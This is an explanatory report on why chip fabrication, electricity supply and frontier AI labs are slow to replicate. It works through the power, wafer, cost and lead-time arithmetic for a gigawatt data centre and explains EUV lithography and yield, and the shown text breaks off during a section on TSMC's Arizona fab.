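# Chip fabrication, electricity supply and frontier AI labs: why they are slow to replicate, and where Europe stands

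## What chips, electricity and AI labs each contribute, and how to judge a country's position

Artificial intelligence of the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude is software called a model, a very large set of numbers, or parameters, that computers have adjusted by working through text, images and code. This adjustment is called training, and running the finished model for users is called inference. Both are essentially multiplication and addition on a scale that no ordinary computer could manage. The strongest models therefore depend on specialised chips, very large supplies of electricity, and a handful of organisations that know how to use both to produce a good model. Few countries have all three. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says that the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's computing power for such models.

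### From a chip design to a working model

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, designs its chips but has them made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. The foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the hardware behind AI, publishes data on chip components, and its *Methodology* for that data puts TSMC's share of world capacity for the most advanced chips at roughly 90%. Much of the arithmetic below relies on Epoch AI's estimates.

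TSMC prints the circuits on silicon discs 300 mm across, called wafers, in a factory called a fab. The printing, or lithography, uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres for the finest work) or extreme ultraviolet light (EUV, 13.5 nanometres). Each generation of manufacturing, called a node, is named in nanometres, such as 3 nm, though the name no longer matches any dimension on the chip. The leading edge is the newest nodes in volume production, those below 5 nm. After printing, machines cut the wafer into rectangles called dies. The yield is the share of dies that work.

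A working die still needs memory that can supply it with data quickly enough. Advanced packaging joins processor dies closely to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a single unit called an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The memory can cost much more than the processor dies. In Nvidia's B200, it accounts for $2,900 of a production cost of about $6,400, compared with $900 for the dies, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*.

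Accelerators work in groups, because a large model does not fit on one. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, split a single model across 160 GPUs to serve its users, according to a March 2026 podcast interview with Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The accelerators therefore go into servers, the servers into racks, and the racks into a data centre with fast links between them, heavy cooling, and power from the grid, on-site generators, or both. The owners are often hyperscalers, the few companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run cloud data centres at the largest scale. The resulting capacity is called compute, which engineers measure in chips, power or arithmetic operations (FLOP).

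A frontier lab is an organisation that uses compute to train models at or near the best level of the day. It contributes data, methods, people who have trained such models before, and customers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a loop in which compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and customers' payments finance the next round of compute. Some labs keep their models' parameters on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone with the hardware can download and run.

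Chips and electricity can partly substitute for each other. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compares test results from Nvidia's new Rubin accelerators with those from the previous generation. Running the same model, Rubin produced about twice as much output per megawatt at moderate speeds, and about four times as much when each user received 200 tokens (fragments of words) a second. A country limited to older chips can make up some of that difference by using more power, and the newest chips matter most to countries that are short of power. Although gigawatts are a good measure of the size of a data centre project, they are therefore a poor measure of how much computing the finished site can do.

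### One campus drawing one gigawatt

Suppose a campus, a group of data-centre buildings on one site, draws a total of 1 gigawatt (GW) at its peak. That rate of electricity use matches the output of a large nuclear power plant, according to Quartz (2026), or the demand of around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

The B200 serves as the example accelerator here because the public evidence on it is good. It draws 1,200 watts, according to notes by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, but the campus has to supply much more than that per chip. Epoch AI estimates that the other components in the server multiply the figure by 1.53, switches and management machines outside the server by a further 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses by a further 1.4 at peak.

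1,200 W × 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 2,930 W for each accelerator

1,000,000,000 W ÷ 2,930 W ≈ 341,000 accelerators

Only about 41% of the electricity reaches the accelerators. The factor of 1.4 is the least certain input. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre estimates uses 1.2 for hyperscalers, which tend to build more efficient sites, and that would raise the count to nearly 400,000.

The Abilene campus in Texas, which OpenAI uses, provides a check on the formula. Oracle reported in September 2026 that six buildings there were ready, with 618 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment, or 103 MW each. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts about 50,000 B200-family accelerators in the first building. That works out to 2,060 W per accelerator before cooling, close to the formula's 2,090 W. The European Union plans publicly supported data centres called AI gigafactories, each with at least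 100,000 advanced accelerators. A gigafactory of the minimum size using these chips would draw just under 300 MW.

The wafers take a little geometry. Each B200 contains two dies of about 800 mm². If the outer 3 mm of a 300 mm wafer is unusable, about 67,900 mm² remains, enough area for 85 such dies. But rectangles do not tile a circle, and the usual correction for incomplete dies at the rim (π × 294 ÷ √(2 × 800), or about 23) leaves 62. That is enough for 31 accelerators if every die works. They do not all work. Epoch AI centres its estimate of die yield on 60% and puts packaging yield somewhere between 65% and 95%. Packaging failures matter here because they destroy good dies along with the memory attached to them. With 80%, the middle of that range:

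341,000 ÷ (31 × 0.60 × 0.80) ≈ 23,000 wafers

Using the extremes of the two yield ranges, the number of wafers could be anywhere from 17,000 to 42,000. Epoch AI estimates that the world produced 640,000 wafers in the last quarter of 2025 at the 5 nm family of nodes, which includes the one used for the B200. At that rate, 23,000 wafers is only a little over three days of output.

Newer accelerators each draw more power, so a given electricity supply can run fewer of them. The table applies the same overheads, die size and yields to Nvidia's B300 and Rubin. Lockwood lists the B300 at 1,400 W, and Hashrate Index gives 190 to 230 kilowatts (kW) for a rack of 72 Rubin accelerators, which already includes the rest of the server.

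| Accelerator | Campus power for each | Number in 1 GW | Wafers for the main dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2.9 kW | 341,000 | 23,000 |
| B300 | 3.4 kW | 293,000 | 20,000 |
| Rubin | 4.2–5.1 kW | 196,000–237,000 | 13,000–16,000 |

Patel's count for a gigawatt of Rubin is far higher: about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of memory. Some of the gap comes from what is counted, since a Rubin rack also contains central processors and network switches made at 3 nm, according to SemiAnalysis. Those seem unlikely to more than triple the total. Lower yields on a newer node may explain part of the rest, and so may measuring the gigawatt as power to the servers instead of power to the whole site. For planning, the evidence supports little more precision than "some tens of thousands of advanced wafers, and several times as many of memory".

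Electricity over a year depends on how hard the campus works. At 80% of its maximum:

1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.80 ≈ 7 terawatt-hours (TWh)

One gigawatt used continuously for a year amounts to 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy. The 80% figure may be too high. Epoch AI's cost model for a typical American site assumes that the computing equipment runs at 71% of capacity and that cooling and losses add an average of only 14%, because cooling demand is below its peak for most of the year. On those assumptions, this campus would use about 5 TWh a year.

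Epoch AI uses a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and electrical works. The campus has 714 MW of such equipment after cooling and losses, so it would cost about $27 billion. Other estimates are higher. The article *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), from Investing.com, reports $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia, and Patel says roughly $50 billion. These estimates do not all measure the gigawatt at the same point, and Bernstein thinks Nvidia's figure reflects future, more expensive generations of chips. A buyer ordering Rubin today should expect to pay well over $27 billion.

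Electricity costs far less than the servers it powers, which explains a good deal of how companies behave. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the American industrial price in Epoch AI's model, seven terawatt-hours costs about $580 million a year. The servers cost nearly $19 billion, or about $4.5 billion a year when spread over their working life at the model's annual rate of 24%. A developer whose servers stand idle for a year because they lack a grid connection therefore loses several times more than one whose electricity price doubles.

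One such campus would rank with the largest now running. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest as of November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of computing equipment. A leading lab would need more than one campus of this size, since Patel estimates that OpenAI ended 2025 with roughly 2 GW in total.

### What "hard to replicate on short timescales" means

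The useful measure is lead time, the time from the decision to build or order something until it works at its intended scale. Three years is a workable threshold. If a newcomer with ample money and political support would still need longer, the thing is hard to replicate on short timescales. The threshold is a judgement, but one reason for it is how quickly the leaders are advancing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months. If that continues, the record in three years will be about 35 times today's.

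A site's measured build time depends on which start and end dates are used. At Abilene, builders began clearing land around May 2024, and the first building was running 16 months later. It took 29 months, until about November 2026, for all eight buildings to be running. The site also had a head start, because its first substation dates from 2022. Announcements tend to count from the groundbreaking to the first building, which can make a three-year project look like a one-year project. Across the sites that Epoch AI had examined by late 2025, reaching 1 GW took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction.

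Money speeds up a step when the inputs already exist somewhere, or when many crews can work at the same time. This is true of data-centre construction, and Amazon has built a data centre in eight months, according to Patel. It also proved true of advanced packaging. Around the start of 2025, four American chip designers were taking 98–99% of TSMC's main packaging capacity. By the end of the year, TSMC had increased its monthly capacity by about 70% and the four designers' share had dropped to 84%, on Epoch AI's estimates.

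Other steps respond to money slowly or hardly at all. A fab takes two to three years to build. The machines inside it can take longer to obtain, because their makers depend on small groups of highly specialised workers who take a long time to train. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of EUV lithography machines, produces about 70 a year, and Patel expects little more than 100 a year by 2030 even if its suppliers expand aggressively. He calculates that three and a half of these machines, costing $1.2 billion in total, can print a gigawatt's worth of chips in a year. Data centres worth tens of billions of dollars depend on that equipment, and the buyers would gladly pay more for it. High-voltage lines often delay new electricity supply. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, notes that a large power plant can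 sometimes be ready to contract sooner than the line to carry its output, which needs permits and land as well as equipment.

When supply is fixed in the short term, buyers have to commit money early to secure a share. According to Patel, Google asked TSMC for more chips late in 2025, after demand for its models jumped, and learned that it could have perhaps 5–10% more for 2026. Nvidia had already secured most of the 3 nm capacity with orders it could not cancel. Google has about as much money as any company and still could not buy more than that, so a government that offers a subsidy in 2027 should not expect to do better.

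### Four questions about a country's position

Rankings of countries in AI often add together things that belong apart. Four questions separate them:

1. What is made or run on the country's territory?
2. Who owns it?
3. Which bottlenecks does the country control?
4. Can someone else withdraw its access?

A bottleneck is a stage of production with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can hold up every later stage. A country can look strong by one test and weak by another, even for the same machine.

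China does well on territory and ownership, because Chinese companies make 7 nm chips in their own fabs in China. But all of China's 7 nm and 14 nm capacity uses DUV machines from ASML, according to Patel, who thinks China will be able to make its own machines by 2030. Until it can, a count of Chinese fabs overstates how far China can expand without foreign consent.

Ireland shows why the location and ownership of data centres should be judged separately. The country hosts a lot of computing, and data centres used 22% of its electricity in 2024, as Marciniak reports. But American companies own the largest of them, and the owner of a cloud decides who may use it and on what terms. The owner and the user of the hardware can also be different companies. At Abilene, Oracle owns the accelerators and OpenAI uses them. If the same arrangement existed in an EU country, very little besides the land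 and the electricity would be local.

The Netherlands is in almost the opposite position to Ireland. It has no leading-edge fab, and its companies do not make accelerators like those in the gigawatt campus. But nobody can currently make such accelerators in quantity without ASML's machines, which gives the Dutch government, and through it Europe (meaning the 27 states of the European Union, without the United Kingdom, Norway or Switzerland), leverage over the whole industry. The United States has leverage too, because the light source in every EUV machine comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego and so within reach of American law.

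Access that seems secure can end suddenly. In June 2026, an American export-control order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for everyone, and businesses and government users in countries allied to the United States lost them without warning, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. How much a withdrawal hurts depends on what the user already holds. A model that runs on a foreign company's servers stops working at once. Downloaded parameters and installed accelerators keep working, but their owner may not be able to buy the next generation of accelerators. Because each generation at least doubles efficiency per megawatt, an owner who can't upgrade will have a shrinking share of the world's compute for the same electricity.

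## How a leading-edge chip is made, and why the skill is slow to copy

A gigawatt campus of B200 accelerators needs about 23,000 wafers, and each can take up to six months to process. Outside China, a company with enough money can buy every machine it needs, but nine out of ten of its large chips could still not work.

### Design, masks and blank wafers

Engineers first describe, in a language resembling computer code, what the chip should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software then turns the description into a circuit of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. The software places each transistor, routes the wires between them, and checks that the circuit will run fast enough and that the fab can print it. These checks require the foundry's own rules and measurements, such as how close two wires may run. A design is therefore tied to one foundry's process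 from early on, and moving it to another means redoing much of the work.

Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German-owned Siemens EDA hold about 80% of the market for this software, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) for the proposed second EU Chips Act. Siemens EDA's tools come mostly from Mentor Graphics, an American company that Siemens bought, so American export controls could reach them too. Such controls are a practical worry because in May 2025 the United States began to require licences for sales of EDA tools to Chinese customers.

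The finished layout goes onto masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one exposure. A leading-edge chip needs dozens of them, and the big foundries make most of their own. The blank wafers come from outside suppliers, who melt extremely pure silicon, pull a single large crystal from it, then cut the crystal into slices and polish them.

### Building up the layers

In the 1950s, chipmakers tried to draw circuits by hand. Anything that touched the surface scratched or dirtied it, as Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* recounts, and printing with light got round the problem. Printing is still the central step in a cycle that the fab repeats for every layer of the chip. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* divides the cycle into seven steps:

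1. A machine deposits a thin film of conductor, insulator or semiconductor.
2. Another machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light.
3. The lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the resist.
4. Baking and developing fix the pattern and leave gaps in the resist.
5. Reactive gases etch away the film under the gaps.
6. Where the transistors need it, a machine fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts, which engineers call doping.
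7. The fab strips off the remaining resist.

The early layers form the transistors, and the later ones form the copper wiring above them. Between cycles, machines clean and polish the wafer and inspect it for stray particles and misplaced edges. ASML describes hundreds of steps, but a count that includes every cleaning and measurement can pass a thousand for a leading-edge chip.

Each layer has to line up with the ones beneath it. If one edge of a single line is misplaced, the whole chip can fail. At this scale, a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter, according to ASML's *Financial performance*.

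### Inside an EUV machine

The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the resist and the angle of the lighting, and for closely spaced lines in a single exposure it cannot fall below 0.25. The best DUV machines, known as immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises their NA to 1.35. At the theoretical limit:

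DUV immersion: 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nm

Standard EUV: 0.25 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 10 nm

High-NA EUV, the newest type: 0.25 × 13.5 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 6 nm

Real machines do somewhat worse. The gap between the first figure and the other two is why the industry put so much effort into EUV light, which is very difficult to produce.

ASML produces EUV light from tin. A generator shoots 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second at 70 metres per second, about 1.4 mm apart. Each is roughly 30 micrometres across, according to IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake. A much stronger pulse then turns the pancake into plasma at around 500,000 degrees, and the plasma gives off EUV light. The laser comes from Trumpf, which developed it with ASML and the optics maker Zeiss, according to Trumpf's *Generation of EUV radiation using a CO2 high-power laser system and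 tin*. Trumpf and Zeiss are both German.

A curved mirror collects the light. Tin debris would soon ruin this mirror, so a stream of gas converts the fragments into compounds that it can carry away, and the mirror lasts well over a year, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. The light then travels through a near-vacuum, because air absorbs it. Glass absorbs it too, so ZEISS builds the optics entirely from mirrors instead of lenses. The system weighs about 3.5 tonnes and has more than 35,000 parts. Even a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten mirrors.

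The mask is also a mirror, with the circuit pattern on its surface. Light bounces off it, and further mirrors shrink the image to a quarter of its size and focus it on the wafer. The wafer sits on a stage that moves in step with the mask while the machine exposes one rectangle after another. ASML's current standard model processes 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous model, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. Each wafer takes about 16 seconds and returns to the machine for every layer that needs EUV.

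The machine can expose a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². The B200's dies, at about 800 mm² each, are close to that limit, so Nvidia had to join two of them to make a bigger chip.

ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, four of them High-NA. The newsletter chippub puts EUV sales that year at €11.6 billion, which works out to about €240 million a machine. A High-NA machine costs around €350 million, according to Silicon Canals. Prices are likely to rise. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that ASML plans increases across its range over the objections of TSMC, its largest customer.

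Output is rising faster than Patel expected. ASML (2026) says it can make around 65 standard EUV machines this year, plans to raise that by 30% in 2027, and is looking into another 30% for 2028. That would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, so ASML could pass 100 a year about two years earlier than Patel forecast. According to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, the company intends to do this without new cleanrooms, partly by testing each machine less and using research space for production. In July it was already close to fully booked for 2027. Gore-Langton's (2026) *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* reports that by October the company was saying even the planned expansion would not fully meet demand. A newcomer placing its first order now would probably wait until 2028.

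The history of these machines suggests that a rival would need a long time to build one. The technology grew out of American and European research programmes. ASML's 2006 prototype took 23 hours to print one wafer, according to the encyclopedia article *Extreme ultraviolet lithography*, and the company shipped its first machine for high-volume manufacturing in 2018. The current model is about 5,000 times as fast as the prototype. WIoT Group says that development took more than 20 years and that each machine has 100,000 parts and modules. Many of those parts come from specialists like Trumpf and Zeiss, so a rival would also have to reproduce the suppliers or persuade them to work for it.

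### Multiple patterning, the way round EUV

A fab without EUV can still print lines closer together than DUV's 36 nm limit. One method is to split the pattern between two masks. The fab prints and etches every second line using the first mask, then coats the wafer again and prints the lines in between using the second. Another method is to print one set of lines, grow a thin wall on each side of every line, and then remove the lines. The remaining walls are twice as dense as the original pattern, though the fab usually needs more masks to cut them to length.

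According to the European Commission, these methods let DUV produce chips down to around the 7 nm node. Going further is possible, but each added exposure raises the cost because it needs its own mask and its own pass through the coater, the lithography machine, the developer and the etcher. A layer with three exposures takes about three times as much machine time as a layer with one. Multiple exposures also introduce a new kind of error, because lines from the second mask can be slightly out of position relative to lines from the first.

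The same trade-off now applies within EUV. Intel found that one exposure on a High-NA machine can replace three on a standard EUV machine, according to Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV*. In July 2026 Intel became the first company to ship high-volume logic chips with some layers printed on High-NA machines, ASML announced in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Two months later, four customers were running ten High-NA machines between them, according to Huang's *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (2026).

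TSMC seems to be in less of a hurry to adopt High-NA. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that SemiAnalysis does not expect the company to use it in volume until about 2029 or 2030, because standard EUV reaches the same resolution with two exposures. Large AI chips are another reason to wait. High-NA optics expose only half the usual area at a time, so a die the size of the B200's needs two exposures stitched together, which would slow one planned High-NA model from 190 wafers an hour to 160. A newcomer can therefore do without these expensive tools for now.

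### The arithmetic of yield

Suppose that a process has 1,000 steps and that each step leaves 99.9% of the product undamaged. Then the share that survives all of them is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, it is:

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

An error rate of one in a thousand would be excellent in most industries, and here it ruins nearly two-thirds of the output.

The same calculation shows how multiple patterning lowers yield. If 20 layers need three exposures each where EUV would need one, and every extra exposure adds six steps, the process grows by 240 steps. At a yield of 99.99% per step, 98% of the product survives those extra steps, but at 99.9% only 79% does. Multiple patterning therefore hurts yield most at a fab that has not yet mastered its process.

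Engineers more often work with defects per unit of area. If defects land at random, and one is enough to kill a die, the yield follows the Poisson formula:

Y = exp(−A × D)

A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. The table compares the B200's 8 cm² dies with a 1 cm² die, typical of a phone processor. The last column recalculates the wafer count for the gigawatt campus, changing only the die yield.

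| Defects per cm² | Yield, 1 cm² die | Yield, 8 cm² die | Wafers for a 1 GW campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.064 | 94% | 60% | 23,000 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 31,000 |
| 0.3 | 74% | 9% | 152,000 |

The first row uses the defect rate implied by Epoch AI's central yield estimate of 60%. At the rate in the last row, a fab could run a reasonable business in phone chips, but it would need more than six times as many wafers as TSMC to make enough chips for the same campus. A claim that a new fab has reached "good yields" is therefore hard to judge without knowing the die size.

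Real fabs use refined models. Defects tend to cluster, so some dies collect several while others escape, and the usual correction is a formula with an extra parameter α for the clustering:

Y = (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α)

With α = 2, a common choice, the 8 cm² die yields 51% at 0.1 defects per cm² and 21% at 0.3. Designers also build in spare circuits, so that a die with a defect in one of many identical units can still be sold with that unit switched off. But some losses are not random, because a particular shape in the design may print badly on every wafer until somebody finds out why. The Poisson yields for large dies are probably too low, but larger dies yield less in every version of the model.

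### Testing, memory and packaging

When the last layer is done, a machine tests each die by touching it with fine probes. Another machine cuts the wafer into separate dies, and only those that passed go on to packaging. For an AI accelerator, TSMC mounts the processor dies and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer with very fine wiring, then mounts that on a larger base, or substrate, which connects it to the circuit board.

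HBM is also hard to make. The manufacturer makes ordinary memory dies, thins them, drills thousands of tiny vertical channels through each one, fills the channels with metal, and bonds the dies into a stack. If a stack has twelve dies and each has a 99% success rate, 89% of stacks work. The B200 package combines eight stacks with two processor dies. If each of those ten parts is attached correctly 98% of the time, 82% of packages work.

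The only significant makers of HBM are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The European Commission cites figures from the analysts IBS that put supply at 56% to 66% of demand, and it expects the memory shortage to last until at least 2027. New memory fabs take a long time to build and to qualify with customers. Extra wafers do not help much in the meantime, because stacking equipment is also in short supply.

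Packaging capacity has been easier to expand with money, as TSMC showed by raising its monthly capacity 70% during 2025. The supply of packaging materials may be harder to increase, so a government could pay for a packaging plant and then have to wait for materials such as glass cloth. Substrates for large chips depend on a type of this cloth that hardly expands when heated, and the Japanese company Nittobo has about 90% of the market. An insulating film in the same substrates comes almost entirely from Ajinomoto.

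The market shares in the following table are the Commission's.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (Germany) | about 80% |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO (Japan) | – |
| Blank EUV masks | AGC, Hoya (Japan) | about 93% |
| Photoresist | JSR, TOK and other Japanese firms | about 90% |
| Advanced deposition chemicals | Merck (Germany), Air Liquide (France) | over half |
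| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | about 92% for the EU |
| Deposition and etching machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | – |
| Inspection machines | KLA (US) | – |
| Leading-edge manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); Intel (US) | – |
| Wafer-cutting machines | Disco and other Japanese firms | over 92% |
| Test machines | Advantest (Japan); Teradyne (US) | – |
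| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | nearly all |
| Substrate film | Ajinomoto (Japan) | about 95% |
| Substrate glass cloth | Nittobo (Japan) | about 90% |

No country, including Taiwan, covers the whole list. TSMC buys its machines and materials from much the same suppliers as other chipmakers, so its lead must come mostly from how it uses them.

### Why the same machines give different results

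Every step has settings, such as temperature, pressure, gas flow and time, and the settings interact. A film that is slightly too thick at step 200 may cause a broken wire at step 900. Such faults are slow to find because the electrical test that reveals them comes at the end of a process lasting up to six months. Fabs shorten the wait by inspecting wafers along the way and running test wafers through only part of the process, but an engineer who needs the final result gets about two attempts a year.

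Volume makes up for this, because a busy fab can try many changes at once and measure small effects. To detect a change that raises yield from 60% to 61% by ordinary statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real effect), engineers need about 37,500 dies made the old way and as many made the new way. At 62 dies per wafer, that is around 1,200 wafers. The world's fabs process that many at the 5 nm family of nodes in about four hours. A pilot line running 1,000 wafers a month would need more than a month of its entire output to test one such change, and raising yield from 9% to 60% takes a great many small improvements.

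Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured this kind of learning across seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992. Costs fell by about 20% each time a company's cumulative production doubled, and a company learned three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one a competitor made. But in five of the seven generations, experience with the previous generation gave no measurable advantage. If that still held, each new node would give newcomers a fresh chance to enter. It probably holds less well now, since a 2 nm process reuses much of what a company worked out at 3 nm, and the memory chips of the 1980s were far simpler.

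Much of the knowledge is never written down. Experienced technicians know which machine drifts after cleaning, or which fault pattern on a wafer points to a worn part. The Commission says companies build up process knowledge over years, hold it in their staff and guard it as a trade secret. It lists this first among the reasons production has become so concentrated.

The skill is also slow to copy because a foundry learns by making chips, and it needs other companies' designs to make. Those companies have already fitted their designs to TSMC's process and will not redo the work for a foundry with poor yields. Having few customers also raises the cost of each wafer. The Commission puts the cost of a leading-edge fab at up to $20–30 billion. Suppose a fab costs $25 billion, can process 35,000 wafers a month, and has to pay for itself in five years. At full capacity, it must recover about $12,000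 per wafer, on top of the cost of silicon and staff. At 30% of capacity, that rises to about $40,000, and a low yield spreads it over fewer working chips.

A fab also benefits from having suppliers nearby. When a machine stops, its operators want the manufacturer's technician that day and the spare part within hours. Materials are also less interchangeable than they look. Changing the supplier of a gas, or only the type of cylinder it comes in, typically means testing the process again, which can take weeks or months and uses up wafers. A foundry in Taiwan has these suppliers and many trained engineers around it. A fab in a new region has to attract suppliers, which have little reason to come for a single customer.

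### Whether money and hired engineers are enough

There is a serious case that chipmaking skill is easier to copy than it seems. Machine makers install their equipment and help to tune it. Engineers take their experience with them when they change employers, despite legal restrictions. Three separate companies have learned to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a rich and determined competitor can master even the industry's most difficult products. Irwin and Klenow's findings also suggest that incumbents' experience may lose some of its value with each new generation of chips.

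Intel is the best available test of how hard it is to catch up. It has decades of experience, thousands of process engineers and large fabs, and it was the first company to install a High-NA machine. It has a working leading-edge process, and its High-NA chips match the yields of those made on standard EUV machines. Yet it has struggled to win outside customers for its foundry, which the Commission cites as evidence of how entrenched customer relationships are. With enough money and engineers, a company that already knew a great deal could develop the technology, but that did not bring in the orders. A newcomer would need both the technology and the customers, and it would start well behind Intel on the technology.

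Hiring specialists also has limits, even for a newcomer with a large budget. An etching specialist knows etching, and perhaps how it interacts with the neighbouring steps at a former employer. To transfer a whole process, the newcomer needs hundreds of people whose knowledge fits together, and they must then adapt it to different machines.

Time may be the hardest constraint. A fab takes two to three years to build, and its first wafers can take another six months. Even if everything goes well, the first test results arrive around the three-year threshold for "hard to replicate", and learning from volume production starts only then. A newcomer with money and hired engineers can probably produce working leading-edge chips in four or five years. Making large AI dies at a competitive cost would take longer, and how much longer depends on whether customers place orders while yields are still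 poor. Projects in Arizona, Japan and China have each tried a different mix of money, borrowed staff and machines, and their timelines are the best check on the four-to-five-year estimate.

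## Attempts to reproduce leading-edge production in the United States, Japan and China

TSMC took about four and a half years in Arizona, from its announcement in May 2020 to volume production in the last quarter of 2024, even though it was copying a process that already worked in Taiwan. A newcomer ought to need longer than an established chipmaker, which raises doubt about whether one could produce working leading-edge chips in four or five years.

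### From bare land to volume production

A fab needs a site with steady electricity, plenty of water and ground that hardly vibrates, plus permits for construction, emissions and dangerous chemicals. Contractors then build the shell and the cleanroom, a hall with constantly filtered air where the wafers travel. Before the production machines are installed, engineers check that temperature, pressure and humidity hold steady, as Tom's Hardware explains. Most machines take hours or days to install and tune, but lithography machines take much longer. The first group of machines takes months to work together well enough to make chips in small volumes.

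The next step is process qualification, in which engineers run test wafers until the results match those of an existing fab, if there is one, and customers try out their own designs on the new line. Volume production starts at a low rate and increases as more machines arrive.

Exyte, a German company that builds fabs, estimates that construction takes about 19 months in Taiwan, 34 in Europe and 38 in the United States, where the building also costs about twice as much as in Taiwan. TSMC's latest plans are consistent with the Taiwanese figure. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that in October 2026 TSMC announced an extra 3 nm fab in Tainan and promised volume production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. Taiwanese crews work around the clock and permits come quickly. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in January 2025 that every step in Arizona had needed a permit and that approvals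 took at least twice as long as in Taiwan.

The table breaks down these totals for a $25 billion fab. The months for Taiwan are a rough division of Exyte's total, and those for Arizona come from TSMC's dates for its first three fabs there.

| Stage | Taiwan | Arizona | Cost at Taiwanese prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | a few months, often on prepared land | 11 months (first fab) | small |
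| Shell and cleanroom | about 12 months | 20 months (first fab), 29 months (third fab, planned) | about $6 billion |
| Tool installation and process qualification | 6–9 months | 22–24 months (first fab), 7–11 months (second fab, planned) | about $19 billion, nearly all for machines |
| Climb to full volume | 6–12 months | a year or more | mainly staff and wafers |

Machines cost about the same everywhere, so doubling the price of the building raises the total cost by about $6 billion, or a quarter. In January 2023, TSMC's finance chief said that buildings in the United States could cost four to five times as much as in Taiwan. He was speaking during the company's first Arizona project, so his figure is probably a poor guide to later ones.

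A fab's building can also be finished months before its machines arrive. TSMC completed the structure of its second Arizona fab in 2025 (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026), but was not due to start moving machines in until the last quarter of 2026 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026).

All of these times are for companies that already have a process to install. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that developing a new node, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years, giving A14, the node after 2 nm, as an example. Construction can overlap with development, but a company cannot start production in a new fab without a working process.

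### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC originally committed $12 billion to a fab that would make 5 nm chips from 2024. In July 2023 it postponed the start to 2025 because it could not find enough workers who knew how to install its machines. It sent technicians from Taiwan, and with their help the fab began volume production in late 2024 after all, using N4, an improved member of the 5 nm family.

TSMC reports that the yield is comparable to that of its Taiwanese fabs. Outsiders cannot check this, but its customers' orders make it believable. Apple expects the fab to make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, according to GeekRadar. If these average 1 cm², the size of a phone processor, a wafer holds about 614 of them, and 94% work at the defect rate assumed earlier for TSMC:

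100,000,000 ÷ (614 × 0.94) ≈ 173,000 wafers a year, or about 14,000 a month

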